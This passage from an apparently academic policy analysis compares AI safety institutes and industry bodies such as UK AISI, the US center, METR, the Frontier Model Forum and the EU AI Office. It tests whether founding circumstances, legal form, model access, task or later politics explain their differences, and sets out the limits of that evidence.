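### The cases against the predictions

In this table, "yes" means that an explanation would have led an observer to expect the result, and "no" means that it would not.

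| Result | Founding | Legal form | Model access | Task | Later politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI had more money and staff than the US center by 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The two institutes diverged after 2025 | Doubtful | No | No | Partly, after the US center gained new duties | Yes |
| The US center stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 | No | Explains only why it was easy | No | No | Yes |
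| INPO was strict and Responsible Care was lax, though both followed accidents | No | No | Not tested | Partly | Partly, through regulators |
| UK AISI and METR criticize developers, but the Forum does not | Yes | Possibly | No | Possibly | Unclear |
| The EU AI Office can compel developers and the others cannot | Yes | Part of the result | Part of the result | Yes | Unclear |

The circumstances of founding matter most clearly in staffing, where they explain why UK AISI could hire more people early on. But bodies with very different founders all want the same kind of recruit because experienced testers are scarce, and this shortage would exist whoever had set the bodies up.

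A body's founding also explains its initial claim to legitimacy. Voters can remove the ministers responsible for UK AISI, but they have no say over the Forum's board. Later decisions can change that claim, as when South Korea's legislature gave an existing institute a basis in law.

Whether the circumstances of founding explain differences in independence depends on whom a body needs to be independent of. Company founders seem to make a body less likely to criticize companies, at least while they remain in charge. Being founded by a government does not protect a body from later governments. In the American case, the interference resulted from later politics, and the center had so little defense against it because it lacked a statute.

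### What these cases cannot settle

Six comparisons are too few to choose confidently among five explanations, especially because some bodies appear in several comparisons. Changing one or two judgments in the table could change which explanation looks best.

The Forum and the first state institutes are also only about three years old. By comparison, the agencies in Lewis's data had a median life of ten years, and Stinchcombe's builders kept their methods for centuries. A feature that has lasted since 2023 may be a permanent result of how these bodies were founded, or it may be that nobody has changed it yet.

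The differences are hard to explain mainly because founders chose each body's form to suit a purpose. A government that wants companies to cooperate will probably create a testing body without legal powers, and that body will try to keep the companies cooperative. Its behavior could come from its founders' aims, its lack of powers or its need for access. Nobody assigned these features at random, so comparing the body with a regulator can't show how much each one contributed to its behavior.

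Two future developments would give better evidence of whether founding circumstances matter. If Congress passed H.R. 9363, the US center would gain a statute, but its founding circumstances would be unchanged. If it then resisted political pressure better under a similar administration, that would suggest that legal form explains the difference. SAFA would test the effect of circumstances, because three of the Forum's four founders are planning it under much more political pressure than they faced in 2023. If SAFA, like the Forum, had no penalties for its members, that would suggest that who founds a body matters more than the political pressure at the time.
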